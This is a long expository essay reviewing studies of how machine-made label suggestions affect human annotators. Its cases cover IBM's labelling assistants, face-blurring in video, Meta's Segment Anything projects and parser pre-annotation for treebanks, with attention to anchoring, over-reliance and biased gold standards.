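Desmond and colleagues offer a different explanation for the gap. They measured how evenly each assistant divided its probability among the labels, and found that the weak one often gave a single label a very high score, whether or not that label was right. They conjecture that seeing wrong labels with high scores made people suspicious, so they checked the weak assistant's suggestions more carefully. The strong assistant was right more often and gave more moderate scores, which may have led people to trust it even when it was wrong.

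Label spreading itself may explain why the assistant with fewer examples was more confident. The bars for each message add up to 100%, so each bar shows a label's share of the influence that reaches the message, however weak the total. With one seed per category, a message might be two links from the nearest seed and four from the next. At scikit-learn's default α of 0.2, which the researchers probably kept, those seeds have weights of 0.04 and 0.0016, other things being equal, and the nearer seed's label gets a bar of 96%. A long bar from the weak assistant may therefore mean only that no other seed was near. With 221 seeds, many from the borders between categories, most messages have seeds of several categories close by, and the percentages even out.

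The conjecture is plausible, but the experiment can't test it properly because the assistants differed in accuracy as well as confidence. Being right more often could have raised people's trust whatever the bars showed. Confident mistakes could also have the opposite effect, since a long bar beside a wrong label gives people a reason to choose it. The clearest complaint about confident mistakes came from someone who used the strong assistant: "Sometimes it was clearly way off the mark and had very high confidence." A better test would give two groups the same suggestions in the same order and change only the length of the bars.

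### One label for a whole group

Even with suggestions, participants spent about nine seconds on each message. Labelling messages in batches can save much more time. In a 2021 experiment, members of the same IBM team, led by Zahra Ashktorab, compared batch labelling with labelling one message at a time. They also varied the algorithm's quality to see how it affected over-reliance, and tried ways to reduce that over-reliance.

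A batch can produce errors in two ways. The simpler is that the suggested label is wrong for the whole group. If a tool gathers ten requests to cancel roaming and suggests "Activate Roaming", one careless click creates ten wrong labels. An annotator labelling the messages one at a time would have to make the same mistake ten times, with ten chances to notice it.

Labelling messages in groups doesn't necessarily produce more errors in total. Suppose an annotator makes one careless approval in every hundred actions. Labelling 1,000 messages one by one takes 1,000 actions and produces about ten wrong labels. Labelling them in groups of ten takes 100 actions and leads to about one careless approval, which also produces ten wrong labels. The total grows only if people are less careful per action with groups than with single messages, which is quite possible because a screen full of similar messages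 is easy to skim.

But the errors are scattered in the first case, while in the second all ten are in one group of similar messages. Label spreading is much worse at correcting errors grouped this way, and may spread them to messages outside the group. One click could also mislabel every example of a rare category.

The second kind of error occurs when the label is right for most of the group but not all of it. The strong assistant's first choice was wrong on 41% of the test messages, so if a tool had grouped those messages by predicted label, about four in ten would have been in the wrong group. A tool can reduce such errors by grouping only high-confidence predictions, but the weak assistant was often confident when it was wrong.

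The same problem appears in *A Cost Efficient Approach to Correct OCR Errors in Large Document Collections* (2019), which uses clustering to correct mistakes made by software that reads scanned pages. The method groups words by their appearance and by the text that the software read, but words that don't belong still get into the clusters. If the system then corrects each cluster automatically, those words receive the wrong correction, and an annotator has to go back through every cluster to find them. A person who labels the clusters can spot the misplaced words by eye and can also fix a repeated mistake for a whole group at once.

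In some tools, the user's main task is to find misplaced items. In Plud, an image-labelling tool from *Collaborative Learning of Semi-Supervised Clustering and Classification for Labeling Uncurated Data* (2020), the user looks at a cluster, selects the images that don't belong, and gives the rest one label. The researchers compared this with a page of unsorted thumbnails, from which the user picked out all the images of one class at a time. Clustering made labelling much faster with both 150 and 300 images. But they timed only one user, and the timings don't measure how many misplaced images that person overlooked.

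The other items in a group can also influence how people judge each one. Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues studied batches in which workers see several items together but still judge each one separately, and they note that this influence can add errors to the labels. In batch labelling, the other messages could make a mismatch easier or harder to notice. A question about roaming charges might stand out among nine requests to cancel roaming, or the annotator might mistake it for another request to cancel.

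### Making people think first

One possible remedy is to use cognitive forcing functions, measures that make annotators think for themselves before they rely on the machine. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), the IBM researchers tested three of them on a related task, creating example conversations to train a model to answer employees' questions about matters such as benefits. The annotator asked a question, a language model drafted an answer from a company document, and the annotator corrected the draft. Thirty-four people each did eight of these tasks, and some of the drafts contained hallucinations, statements that the document did not support.

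Hallucinations made the finished answers significantly worse. The forcing functions improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from hallucinations. People often kept their own correct answer and added the model's text to it, even when the two contradicted each other. Those who relied too heavily on the model's text produced worse data.

An annotator who sorts messages can't do this, because each message gets only one label and the annotator must choose between the two. Forcing people to think first might therefore work better for labels than for written answers. It would also take less effort with batches than with single messages, because a tool could ask the annotator to name a group of ten messages before it reveals the suggested label, which adds one step instead of ten. This would help annotators catch a label that is wrong for the whole group, but it would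 do little to expose the two or three messages that don't belong.

Ashktorab and colleagues also found that participants who had to formulate their own answer first on some tasks used more of the model's text on the tasks where they didn't have to. The researchers think participants were probably making up for the earlier effort. If annotators behave the same way, requiring them to think carefully about some of the groups may lead them to think less carefully about the others.

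### Handing over the rest of the work

IBM's tools also let the annotator stop labelling and leave the remaining items to the model. *Semi-Automated Data Labeling* (Desmond, Duesterwald and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which a model learns from the annotator's decisions and begins to recommend labels. The system tracks how often the model and the annotator agree and reports this at a series of checkpoints, where the annotator can delegate the rest of the task to the model. *AI Assisted Data Labeling*, a short description of a demonstration, describes the same progression from manual to assisted to automatic labelling and calls these points "readiness checkpoints".

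Agreement is a doubtful measure of a model's readiness to work alone if annotators have seen its suggestions. In the experiment with customer messages, people agreed with the strong assistant's first choice 64% of the time, although it was right only 59% of the time. A readiness check based on agreement would have overstated the strong assistant's accuracy by about five points and the weak assistant's by only one. The more willing people are to accept wrong suggestions, the sooner a model will seem ready to work alone, and after that nobody may be checking its labels. A simple safeguard would be to hide the suggestions on a random sample of items and measure agreement only on those.

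The next version of the tool keeps a person involved in the automatic stage. *AI Assisted Data Labeling with Interactive Auto Label* (Desmond, Brachman and colleagues, 2022) presents an interface in which the annotator can group predicted labels, review them and apply them to many items at once. The tool selects representative examples for the annotator to label at the start, which addresses the team's earlier warning about skewed seeds. It also displays measures of how good its assistance is.

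Interactive Auto Label, unlike the assistants in the experiment, keeps learning from the annotator's decisions, so a wrong label applied to a group may also affect later suggestions.

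## Boxes that follow a face through a video

In video, similar items are already grouped. A face that stays on screen for ten seconds at 30 frames a second appears in 300 frames, and a tool can treat the 300 boxes around it as one track, so that one decision covers them all, as one label covers a batch of customer messages. Missing suggestions matter more here than with messages. If someone blurs the faces in street footage to protect passers-by, even one missed face can reveal who a person is, which is worse than a false box blurring a patch of wall.

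### How boxes become a track

A detector examines each frame and proposes boxes, each with a confidence score. A tracker then works out which boxes in successive frames surround the same face, often by measuring how much they overlap:

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

IoU (intersection over union) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. If a face moves sideways by a quarter of the width of its box, the IoU of the old and new boxes is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. Most faces move much less than that between frames, so matching their boxes is usually easy. If the detector misses the face for a few frames, the tracker can fill in the boxes for those frames.

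A tracking error in one frame carries over to later frames. When two people cross, for example, the tracker may jump from one face to the other and follow the wrong person from then on. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's current model for finding and following objects guards against such errors. The model, also called SAM 3, tracks masks, which mark the exact pixels an object covers, instead of boxes. In each frame it predicts where every tracked object has moved, runs the detector again, and compares the two results. A track gains a point for each frame in which a detection matches it and loses a point for each frame without a match. If a new track's total is below zero after about half a second, the model deletes it. Every 16 frames, the model also restarts a track from the latest detection if the two overlap closely and both have high confidence.

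The points system removes false detections that last only a few frames. It would probably also remove a real face that appears just as briefly, and an annotator who saw only the finished tracks could not tell that the detector had found it.

### What each correction costs

*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2024) studied annotators who marked faces in video for blurring. An annotator who agreed with a proposed track did nothing. Deleting a false track took two clicks. Adding a missed face meant drawing its boxes by hand, and the work grew with the number of frames the face appeared in.

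The usual score for a detector ignores these differences. It combines precision, the share of proposed boxes that are right, with recall, the share of real faces that have a box:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it gives equal weight to a false box and a missed face. Two detectors with the same F1 can therefore leave annotators very different amounts of work. In the invented example below, a video contains 100 faces, and adding a missed one takes 20 actions on average.

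| | Cautious AI | Eager AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real faces proposed | 84 | 96 |
| False tracks proposed | 5 | 20 |
| Precision | 94% | 83% |
| Recall | 84% | 96% |
| F1 | 89% | 89% |
| Clicks to delete the false tracks | 10 | 40 |
| Actions to add the missed faces | 320 | 80 |

The eager AI makes 24 mistakes and the cautious one makes 21, but correcting the eager AI's mistakes takes 120 actions, compared with 330 for the cautious one's. The eager AI's mistakes would still take fewer actions to correct if adding a face took only three actions. This assumes that the annotator notices every mistake. A false box is easier to notice than a missing one because it is visible on the screen.

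### The experiment

Xu and colleagues compared three groups of professional annotators, 78 people in all, who worked a total of 3,466 hours. One group had no AI. Another had a "restrained" AI, which proposed only high-confidence boxes. The third had a "zealous" AI, which also proposed low-confidence ones.

| | No AI | Cautious AI | Eager AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the finished annotations | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
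| Hours per 30-second video | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

On their own, the two AIs had F1 scores of 93.4% and 90.9%, both lower than the unaided annotators' score. Annotators who used either AI did better than both the unaided group and the AIs alone, so they clearly improved on the proposals.

The two assisted groups had almost the same F1, but the eager AI cut the work on a 30-second video by about 19 minutes, compared with 8 for the cautious AI. At these rates, an hour of footage would take about 126 hours to annotate without AI, 109 with the cautious AI and 88 with the eager one.

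Recall was highest in the group with the eager AI. Its F1 was no higher than the cautious group's, so its precision was presumably lower, meaning that annotators left more false boxes in place. That trade-off is good for blurring faces but worse for training a face detector, which would learn to detect faces that aren't there.

Xu and colleagues explain the eager AI's advantage by the fact that finding and adding missed faces takes annotators more work than deleting wrong boxes. It therefore makes sense for the machine to find as many faces as possible and leave people to delete its mistakes. The eager AI's doubtful boxes may also have drawn attention to parts of the picture that annotators would otherwise have skipped, since even a slightly misplaced box makes someone look there.

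### Faces that the machine leaves out

A face that the AI misses can lead to an omission error, because an annotator who sees boxes around eight faces in a crowd may assume that there are only eight. The higher recall with the eager AI fits this idea, since that AI missed fewer faces. But recall would also be higher if the AI had no effect on how carefully annotators searched, because they would have fewer faces left to find.

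To separate the two explanations, researchers need an unaided baseline for just the faces that the AI missed, because overall recall can hide the difference. Suppose a video has 100 faces, and the AI proposes 88 of them. Unaided people find 84 of those 88 and 10 of the other 12, for a recall of 94%. People with the AI keep all 88 but find only 8 of the other 12, for a recall of 96%. Overall recall is higher with the AI, but people miss four of the 12 faces it didn't propose, up from two without it.

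The gold standard makes this harder to measure. Xu and colleagues built it from equal numbers of manual and assisted annotations, so half of the evidence about where the faces were came from people who had seen an AI's proposals. If the AI missed a face and the assisted annotators therefore overlooked it, the face was less likely to enter the gold standard, and if it was left out, nobody lost a point for missing it. If the AI proposed a doubtful box, such as one around a blurred figure in the distance, and assisted annotators kept it, the box was more likely to count as a real face. If it did, unaided annotators who had left it out would lose recall.

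Both distortions favour the assisted groups, so part of their 2.4-point F1 lead over the unaided group may come from the scoring. Using equal numbers from each side reduces the problem but can't remove it. The distortions probably matter less when comparing the two assisted groups with each other, and they don't affect the times. The finding that the eager AI saved more work is therefore more reliable than the finding that either AI improved accuracy.

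A cleaner design would have several people label a sample of videos independently, without any AI, and use only their labels for scoring. This would take more than an hour of work for every 30 seconds of video, but a small sample would be enough, especially if the researchers chose scenes in which the AI was likely to miss faces.

### After the assistance ends

In a second phase, Xu and colleagues had everyone work without the AI. The people who had used the cautious AI were now slower than both other groups and found fewer faces than the people who had used the eager AI.

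Xu and colleagues call this a negative training effect, meaning that working with the cautious AI left people worse at the task. The comparison with the group that never had an AI suggests that the cautious AI harmed performance, at least speed, rather than just helping less than the eager one.

Users of the cautious AI may have found fewer faces afterwards because of what they had learned to look for. They mostly saw boxes around clear faces, and may have come to rely on those boxes to show them where to look. Users of the eager AI spent the first phase judging small, blurred and partly hidden faces, and may have kept up the habit. The cautious AI's users were perhaps also slower because they had to learn to search the whole picture again. Lack of practice at drawing boxes seems a less likely explanation, because the cautious AI missed more faces than the eager one, so its users should have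 had more practice at adding them.

With 78 people divided among three groups, a few slow annotators could also account for some of the difference. Still, the result matters for any company that trains new annotators with suggestions switched on and later has them label a test set without suggestions, because their labels are not quite an unaided baseline.

### Meta's Segment Anything projects

Meta's Segment Anything projects use proposals on a much larger scale, and they often have one group of people draw masks and another check them. The first project, *Segment Anything* (2023), dealt with still images. Annotators began by making masks with the model's help, and the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14 as Meta repeatedly retrained the model on the results. In the next stage, the model made some masks automatically and annotators added others. The time for each added mask rose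 back to 34 seconds because the remaining objects were harder. In the last stage, the model worked without annotators. The finished collection contains 1.1 billion masks.

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to video. An annotator marks an object in one frame, and the model tracks it through the other frames, producing a "masklet", a mask that follows the object over time. Where the masklet is wrong, the annotator clicks on the object or on an area the mask should not cover, and the model recalculates the masklet from there.

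Ravi and colleagues tested this in a controlled comparison with 452 masklets in 169 videos. Three sets of annotators marked the same objects, each using one of three successive versions of the tools. The first set masked every frame separately, with the image model's help but no propagation. The researchers used these masks as the reference and counted a mask from a later version as close if its IoU with the reference was above 0.75.

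| | Frame by frame | Early propagation | SAM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per frame | 37.8 s | 7.4 s | 4.5 s |
| Frames edited by hand | 100% | 23% | 19% |
| Masks close to the reference | – | 86% | 89% |
| Same, small objects | – | 71% | 73% |
| Same, large objects | – | 98% | 100% |

At the six frames a second Meta used, following one object through a 14-second video would take about 53 minutes frame by frame and 6 minutes with SAM 2. The masks for large objects hardly changed. More than a quarter of the masks for small objects were not close to the reference, but this doesn't show that propagation made them worse. Small objects are hard to outline consistently, and a difference of a few pixels lowers their IoU a lot. No second group repeated the frame-by-frame work, so we don't know how often two annotators working that way would have matched each other.

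The comparison also can't measure missed objects, because all the annotators were given the same objects to follow. For the main dataset, Meta showed annotators videos with the approved automatic masklets filled in and asked them to find difficult objects that didn't have one. This makes searching for missed objects a separate task, which may be a useful precaution elsewhere.

Separate annotators then judged whether each masklet followed its object correctly throughout the video. They sent faulty ones back for correction and rejected those whose object had no clear boundary. The model generated about 70% of the dataset's 642,600 masklets automatically, so for most of the data people only approved or rejected its output. The controlled comparison tested the people who made the masks, not these verifiers. To reduce the risk of bias in its validation and test data, Meta had annotators make those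 masks frame by frame without SAM 2.

### Checking with people and with AI

SAM 3 looks for every object that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". Meta released a faster version, SAM 3.1, on 27 March 2026. To produce the training data for SAM 3, one model proposes phrases for an image and another proposes masks for each phrase. A verifier accepts or rejects each mask. A second verifier then checks whether the accepted masks cover every matching object. A person adds any missing masks.

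At first, people did all the checking. Carion and colleagues then trained AI verifiers on those people's decisions, and the verifiers took over much of the work. In one experiment, Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labelling the same images with detailed food and drink terms. The last row below is an average for the usual mix, in which 88.5% of the phrases describe something that isn't in the image.

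| Seconds of human work per phrase | From scratch | One person corrects proposals | Separate human checks, then correction | AI checks, then human correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 236 | 205 | 207 | 152 |
| Object absent | 71 | 70 | 30 | 6 |
| Usual mix | 90 | 86 | 50 | 23 |

Proposals alone saved only four seconds. Splitting the work into separate checks saved far more, mainly when the object was absent, presumably because a verifier can confirm that there is nothing to mark without doing the whole drawing task. The AI verifiers then halved the remaining time.

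The mix of phrases may also protect against careless acceptance. Meta deliberately includes plausible but wrong phrases, such as "tabby cat" for an image of a Siamese cat, and keeps the ones that still lead SAM 3 to mark something. Verifiers therefore see wrong proposals regularly, and anyone who accepted everything would make many mistakes.

Carion and colleagues also compared human and AI verifiers. For images that several people had checked, they set one person's answer aside and treated the majority answer of the others as correct. People judged masks correctly 75% of the time and the AI 77.7%. For exhaustivity, people were right 81.8% of the time and the AI 81.1%. Carion and colleagues conclude from this that all four ways of labelling produce annotations of similar quality.

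The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Everyone in the majority had seen the same proposed masks. If most of them accepted a plausible but wrong mask, the test counts that answer as correct. An AI verifier trained on such decisions could learn the same leniency and score well because of it. The test measures how well verifiers agree after seeing a proposal, but not how the proposal affected their judgement.

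The AI verifiers also need the most help with exhaustivity. In a new subject area, they usually judge masks as well as people do without extra training, but they are worse at telling whether something is missing until they have been trained on a few thousand examples from that area. Carion and colleagues found a related weakness when they trained SAM 3 on new food data. Data checked only by AI eventually worked almost as well as data that people had checked and corrected, if they mixed in high-quality general data. Without that mixture the gap was wider, and they attribute it mainly to missing objects that no person had added.

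### Proposals that slowed people down

Carion and colleagues' video comparison comes closer to measuring how proposals affect people. For about 670 pairs of a video and a phrase, annotators either marked all the matching objects from scratch or went through the full process of checking and correcting SAM 3's proposals. All the verifiers were human.

| | From scratch | Proposals, checks and correction |
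|---|---|---|
| Time per video and phrase | 38 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Masklets per video and phrase | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Total masklets | 1,700 | 1,860 |

With the proposals, Meta's process took 40% longer and produced 9% more masklets. Carion and colleagues think the proposals drew annotators' attention to places where objects might be, which is also a plausible reason for the higher recall with Xu and colleagues' eager AI. The results for speed may be opposite because Meta's process involves more checking. People verify the video and phrase, correct the masklets, and then search again for anything missing.

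That last search could explain the extra masklets, since the people who worked from scratch may not have had an equivalent second look. Some of the extra masklets could also be false proposals that annotators accepted, and the count alone doesn't separate these from newly found objects. To check, Meta could mix the extra masklets with ones that both processes found and show them to people who don't know which process produced them.

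Meta already has labels for its main image test set that could serve as a baseline for how much people differ without a proposal to influence them. Three people annotated each image and phrase without seeing SAM 3's output, although many of the phrases for absent objects have only one label. Carion and colleagues scored one person's masks against another's on part of the test set, using an F1 averaged over increasingly strict overlap requirements. Randomly chosen pairs scored 63%, and the best-matching pairs 77%. If other annotators now corrected SAM 3's proposals for the same images, researchers could check whether their masks moved towards the model's, including in places where all three unaided people had disagreed with it.

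## Correcting a parser's analysis of sentences

In grammatical annotation, every word gets a label, so software can't skip a word the way it can miss a face in a video. The remaining risk is that the annotator accepts a wrong label.

A part-of-speech tag gives a word's grammatical class, such as noun or verb. A dependency tree links each word to its head, the word it depends on, and names the relation between the two. "You need help" has this analysis:

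| Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation to head |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | pronoun | need | subject |
| need | verb | none (root of the tree) | – |
| help | noun | need | object |

Programs that assign tags are called taggers, and programs that build trees are called parsers. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, give an example in which "help" arrives with the tag for a verb and with the relation that "leave" has in "You need to leave". The head is right, but the tag and the relation are wrong. Researchers score trees in two ways:

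unlabelled attachment score = words with the right head ÷ all words

labelled attachment score = words with the right head and the right relation ÷ all words

With that mistake, the three-word sentence would score 100% on the first measure and 67% on the second.

### The Penn Treebank experiment

A treebank is a collection of sentences with their grammatical analyses. The Penn Treebank, with over 4.5 million words of American English, became the standard test for English parsers. Its annotators corrected software output. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) describes an experiment from the start of the project that compared this method with tagging by hand. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four 2,000-word texts by hand, then corrected a tagger's output for four others.

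| | By hand | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Words with a wrong tag | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Words on which two annotators disagreed | 7.2% | 4.1% |

The tagger's output differed from the gold standard on 9.6% of words, so the annotators must have fixed more than half of its mistakes. Correcting was better on all three measures. Later treebank projects for German, French and Arabic also started from automatic output.

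The design favoured correcting, however. Everyone tagged by hand first and so had more practice by the time they corrected. Their training had also included 15 hours of correcting and only 6 of tagging by hand. The gold standard may also have favoured correcting, because Marcus adapted it from the existing tags of the Brown Corpus, an older collection of texts, and the tagger was trained on the same corpus. Careful hand correction of the gold standard would have removed many shared errors, but perhaps not all. These problems could explain much of the 1.4-point gain in accuracy, but hardly the doubling of speed.

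### Which mistakes remain

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, looked at the mistakes that annotators leave behind. Two annotators tagged 50 Penn Treebank sentences by hand and later corrected machine tags for the same sentences. Half of the sentences had tags from a tagger with 96.4% accuracy, and half had tags from one with 81.6% accuracy.

| Annotator's accuracy | By hand | Correcting |
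|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, good tagger | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Annotator 1, weak tagger | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Annotator 2, good tagger | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Annotator 2, weak tagger | 94.6% | 95.2% |

Annotator 2, the less accurate of the two, did better with either tagger than by hand. Annotator 1 did worse with the weak tagger, getting about 12 more words wrong out of 523. Fort and Sagot thought these mistakes so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them, and both annotators said they had concentrated harder when working by hand. This looks like bias rather than sensible reliance, because Annotator 1 had already tagged at least 12 of those words correctly without help.

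The type of mistake also changed. With the good tagger, Annotator 1 made about nine mistakes in 512 words. Four of them were tagging a past participle as an adjective, a mistake the tagger also tended to make. ("Closed" could be either in "the shop was closed".) When tagging by hand, Annotator 1 made about 18 mistakes in 1,035 words, and no single confusion accounted for more than three. The numbers are very small, but they fit the concern that suggestions replace varied mistakes with repeated ones.

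Fort and Sagot also found that correcting the weak tagger's output did not take significantly longer than correcting the good one's. The weak tagger was trained on only 50 sentences, so this result is encouraging for languages with few resources. But Annotator 1's results show that a tagger can be good enough to save time and still lower a careful person's accuracy. Bernhard (2025) reports in *Pre-annotation Matters* that people annotating an Alsatian dialect adapted their correction effort to how good the machine's labels seemed, which is sensible if their impression is right.

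### Three gold standards for the same sentences

Berzak and colleagues tested the effect on a larger scale. Their annotators were five MIT students who had studied linguistics, trained for two months, and then spent five months annotating essays by learners of English. The experiment used 360 sentences from such essays, with 6,979 words in all. The researchers produced three gold standards:

- For the human standard, one person annotated each sentence from scratch and a second person reviewed it.
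- For the Turbo standard, one person reviewed the output of a parser called Turbo.
- For the RBG standard, one person reviewed the output of a parser called RBG.

For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned four of the students to these jobs and kept the fifth as a judge. Reviewers didn't know whether an analysis came from a person or a parser. To approve a word's analysis, they had to delete a "#" sign beside it, which made it harder to approve a word without looking.

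Berzak and colleagues then scored each parser's original output against all three standards.

| Labelled attachment score | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo standard | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG standard | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers do equally well on the human standard, but each scores higher than the other on the standard made from its own output. On the Turbo standard, RBG appears to make 40% more mistakes than Turbo. A team that used either parser-based standard to choose a parser would probably choose the one that had supplied the suggestions. Language models can gain the same unfair advantage.

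These scores also provide the unaided baseline that the Penn Treebank experiment lacked. People who had not seen any parser's output gave 82.3% of words the same analysis as Turbo, while people who reviewed Turbo's output did so for 89.2%. Some of this seven-point difference could come from the procedure, since two people worked on each sentence of the human standard and only one on each sentence of the Turbo standard. But the people who reviewed RBG's output also worked alone, and they matched Turbo on only 84.4% of words. The gap of nearly five points between the two groups of reviewers is strong evidence of anchoring, because they differed mainly in which parser's output they saw.

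Each parser also scored two to three points higher on the standard made by reviewing the other's output than on the human one. Both were trained on the same treebank and shared some tendencies, so reviewing either parser's output moved the labels closer to what both parsers produced.

### Did the suggestions make the labels worse?

Anchoring does no harm when the suggestion is right. To test whether anchoring lowered quality, Berzak and colleagues showed the judge the places where the standards differed, in random order and without identifying their sources.

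| How often the judge preferred the human version | Part of speech | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All differences from the Turbo standard | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| All differences from the RBG standard | 57% | 61% | 58% |
| Reviewer had approved an analysis that only Turbo gave | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| Reviewer had approved an analysis that only RBG gave | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Reviewer had approved an analysis that both parsers gave | 52% | 58% | 52% |

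The human version was slightly better overall. It differed from the Turbo standard on 444 heads. The judges preferred the human version for about 284 of these and the Turbo standard for about 160. The net difference was just under 2% of words.

The second person who worked on the human standard may explain this difference. That reviewer changed the heads of nearly three words in every hundred, which could account for the whole advantage if most of the changes were improvements. The comparison therefore shows that one person correcting a parser does worse than two people working without one, but not whether one person working from scratch would do better than one correcting a parser.

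The judges' preference was much stronger where the reviewer had approved an analysis that differed from the other parser's. This is partly because of how the researchers selected these cases, since an analysis that matches neither the other parser's output nor the human version is likely to be wrong. Even so, reviewers had looked at these analyses and approved them. Where both parsers gave the same analysis, the judges had almost no preference on tags and relations and a mild one on heads.

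### The Prague experiment

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about correcting. Before annotating two million words of Czech, they tested whether a parser would help. Four annotators worked in two pairs with similar experience on eight texts of 1,250 words from Czech translations of the *Wall Street Journal*. For each text, one pair corrected the parser's trees while the other built trees from scratch, and the pairs swapped roles after each text.

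The experiment tested two other aids. One automatically checked for impossible combinations, such as a word that depends on a noun but has an adverb's label. The other displayed an existing hand-made analysis of the sentence's meaning beside the tree.

| Labelled attachment score | Correcting the parser | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| No other aid | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Automatic checks | 95.3% | 93.9% |
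| Analysis of meaning | 96.5% | 95.9% |
| Both aids | 96.6% | 96.8% |

Each score is uncertain by about half a point, so the parser had no clear effect on people's accuracy. The two other aids together had a larger effect, adding 1.6 points for people who corrected the parser and 2.3 for people who worked from scratch.

Mikulová and colleagues report that annotating from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average as correcting the parser's analysis. The saving varied greatly between people, and one quick annotator gained far more than the rest. If we add up the minutes they list, working from scratch took only about 1.4 times as long. For the full two million words, they estimate that the parser and both aids together would save about 2,000 of 5,400 hours for each pass through the text.

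The gold standard was fairly well protected against the parser's influence. The researchers compared all four annotations of each text, and the people who wrote the guidelines settled every disagreement. Two annotators had never seen the parser's tree, so a parser error could enter the gold standard without review only if both of them had independently made the same error.

Two differences help reconcile the Prague result with Berzak's. In Prague, nobody reviewed the trees that people built from scratch, so the experiment compared one person with a parser against one person without. The Czech parser was also much better suited to its material, which left annotators fewer errors to accept. It scored about 91% on similar newspaper text in an earlier test, though somewhat less in the experiment, while Turbo and RBG scored about 82% on learners' essays.

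### Why agreement can rise faster than accuracy

In the Prague experiment, annotators who used the parser agreed with each other more, though they were hardly more accurate. Mikulová and colleagues attribute the extra agreement to the parser's influence. They count it as a benefit because it makes the data more consistent, but two annotators can also agree because they accepted the same parser error.

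Published accuracy and agreement figures give a rough idea of how often this happens. When only one of two annotators gets a word wrong, they disagree. When both make the same mistake, they agree. If we ignore the rare words on which they make two different mistakes, then

shared mistakes = average mistakes per annotator − disagreements ÷ 2

The table applies this to the Penn Treebank experiment and to the Prague texts with no other aid. The Prague disagreement rates are approximate because they come from rounded kappa scores.

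| Per 100 words | Penn, by hand | Penn, correcting | Prague, from scratch | Prague, correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per annotator | 5.4 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Disagreements between two annotators | 7.2 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| Mistakes that only one of them makes (each) | 3.6 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Mistakes that both make | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

In both experiments, correcting removed a large share of the mistakes that only one person made. It did not reduce the shared mistakes, which roughly doubled in Prague. Correcting removed at most about one in eleven of the errors in the Czech trees, though it would appear to have removed nearly half if judged only by the disagreement rate.

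Shared mistakes are harder to find, because projects often have two people annotate the same text and then examine only their disagreements. In Prague, the two other aids seem to have helped with shared mistakes. When annotators had both aids, the same calculation gives about 1.5 per 100 words with the parser and 1.3 without it.

To measure agreement without any parser's influence, Berzak and colleagues had two people annotate each of 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, and two others review one version each. After review, the two versions had the same tag for 95.7% of words and the same head and relation for 90.3%. Taggers already matched the Penn Treebank's tags for over 97% of words in the standard test set that these sentences came from, which is closer agreement than the trained people reached with each other. One possible reason is that the treebank's tags began as a tagger's output,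 and newer taggers had learned that tagger's tendencies as well as the grammar.

Like IBM's readiness checks, the share of labels that annotators change is a doubtful measure of progress, because it also falls when annotators come to trust the machine more. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a project that built up a parser for medieval Latin over nine rounds of correction. The time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50. The share of words that the annotator corrected fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%, then levelled off. The paper interprets the remaining corrections as a sign that some of the Latin is ambiguous. Most of the fall probably reflects a better parser, because the parser was very poor at the start.

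### Using disagreement between parsers

Berzak and colleagues suggest a compromise in which people review the analysis where several parsers agree and annotate from scratch where the parsers differ. This would hide the suggestions that did the most damage in their experiment and keep most of the time savings. Turbo and RBG gave the same head and relation for 87% of words, so an annotator would have to work out two or three of the 19 words in an average sentence.

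Berzak and colleagues did not test this method, and it has limits. Words in a sentence depend on each other, so the parts a tool fills in could still influence how someone analyses the gaps. Parsers trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. The judges' mild preference on heads covered 424 cases across the two parser-based standards, or about 212 in each. By that count, roughly a third of the net damage from wrongly approved heads came from analyses that both parsers gave, and this method would not prevent that damage.

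Another option is to use the parser only after people have finished annotating. *The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025) describes training a parser on the human annotations of a Tagalog treebank, then prioritizing for review the places where the parser and the annotators disagreed. This way, the parser can't influence the annotators' first answers. But because it is trained on those answers, it will tend to repeat any mistake the annotators made consistently, and the review will miss it.

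Disagreement between models can also mean that an item has no clear answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models classify political texts, for example by whether a speech presents climate change as a security threat. For two of the topics, they picked the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Five experts, two on one topic and three on the other, labelled these texts independently. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed, and 60% of the time on the texts where the models disagreed. With two possible labels, guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

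This test used only 40 texts, taken from the two extremes, but it supports using disagreement between models to find difficult items. It also suggests that having one person label those items from scratch may not be enough. When a reviewer in Berzak's experiment had approved an analysis that only one parser gave, the judges usually preferred the human version, so most of those cases seem to have had a better answer, but many of the political texts may not have had a better answer under the existing guidelines.

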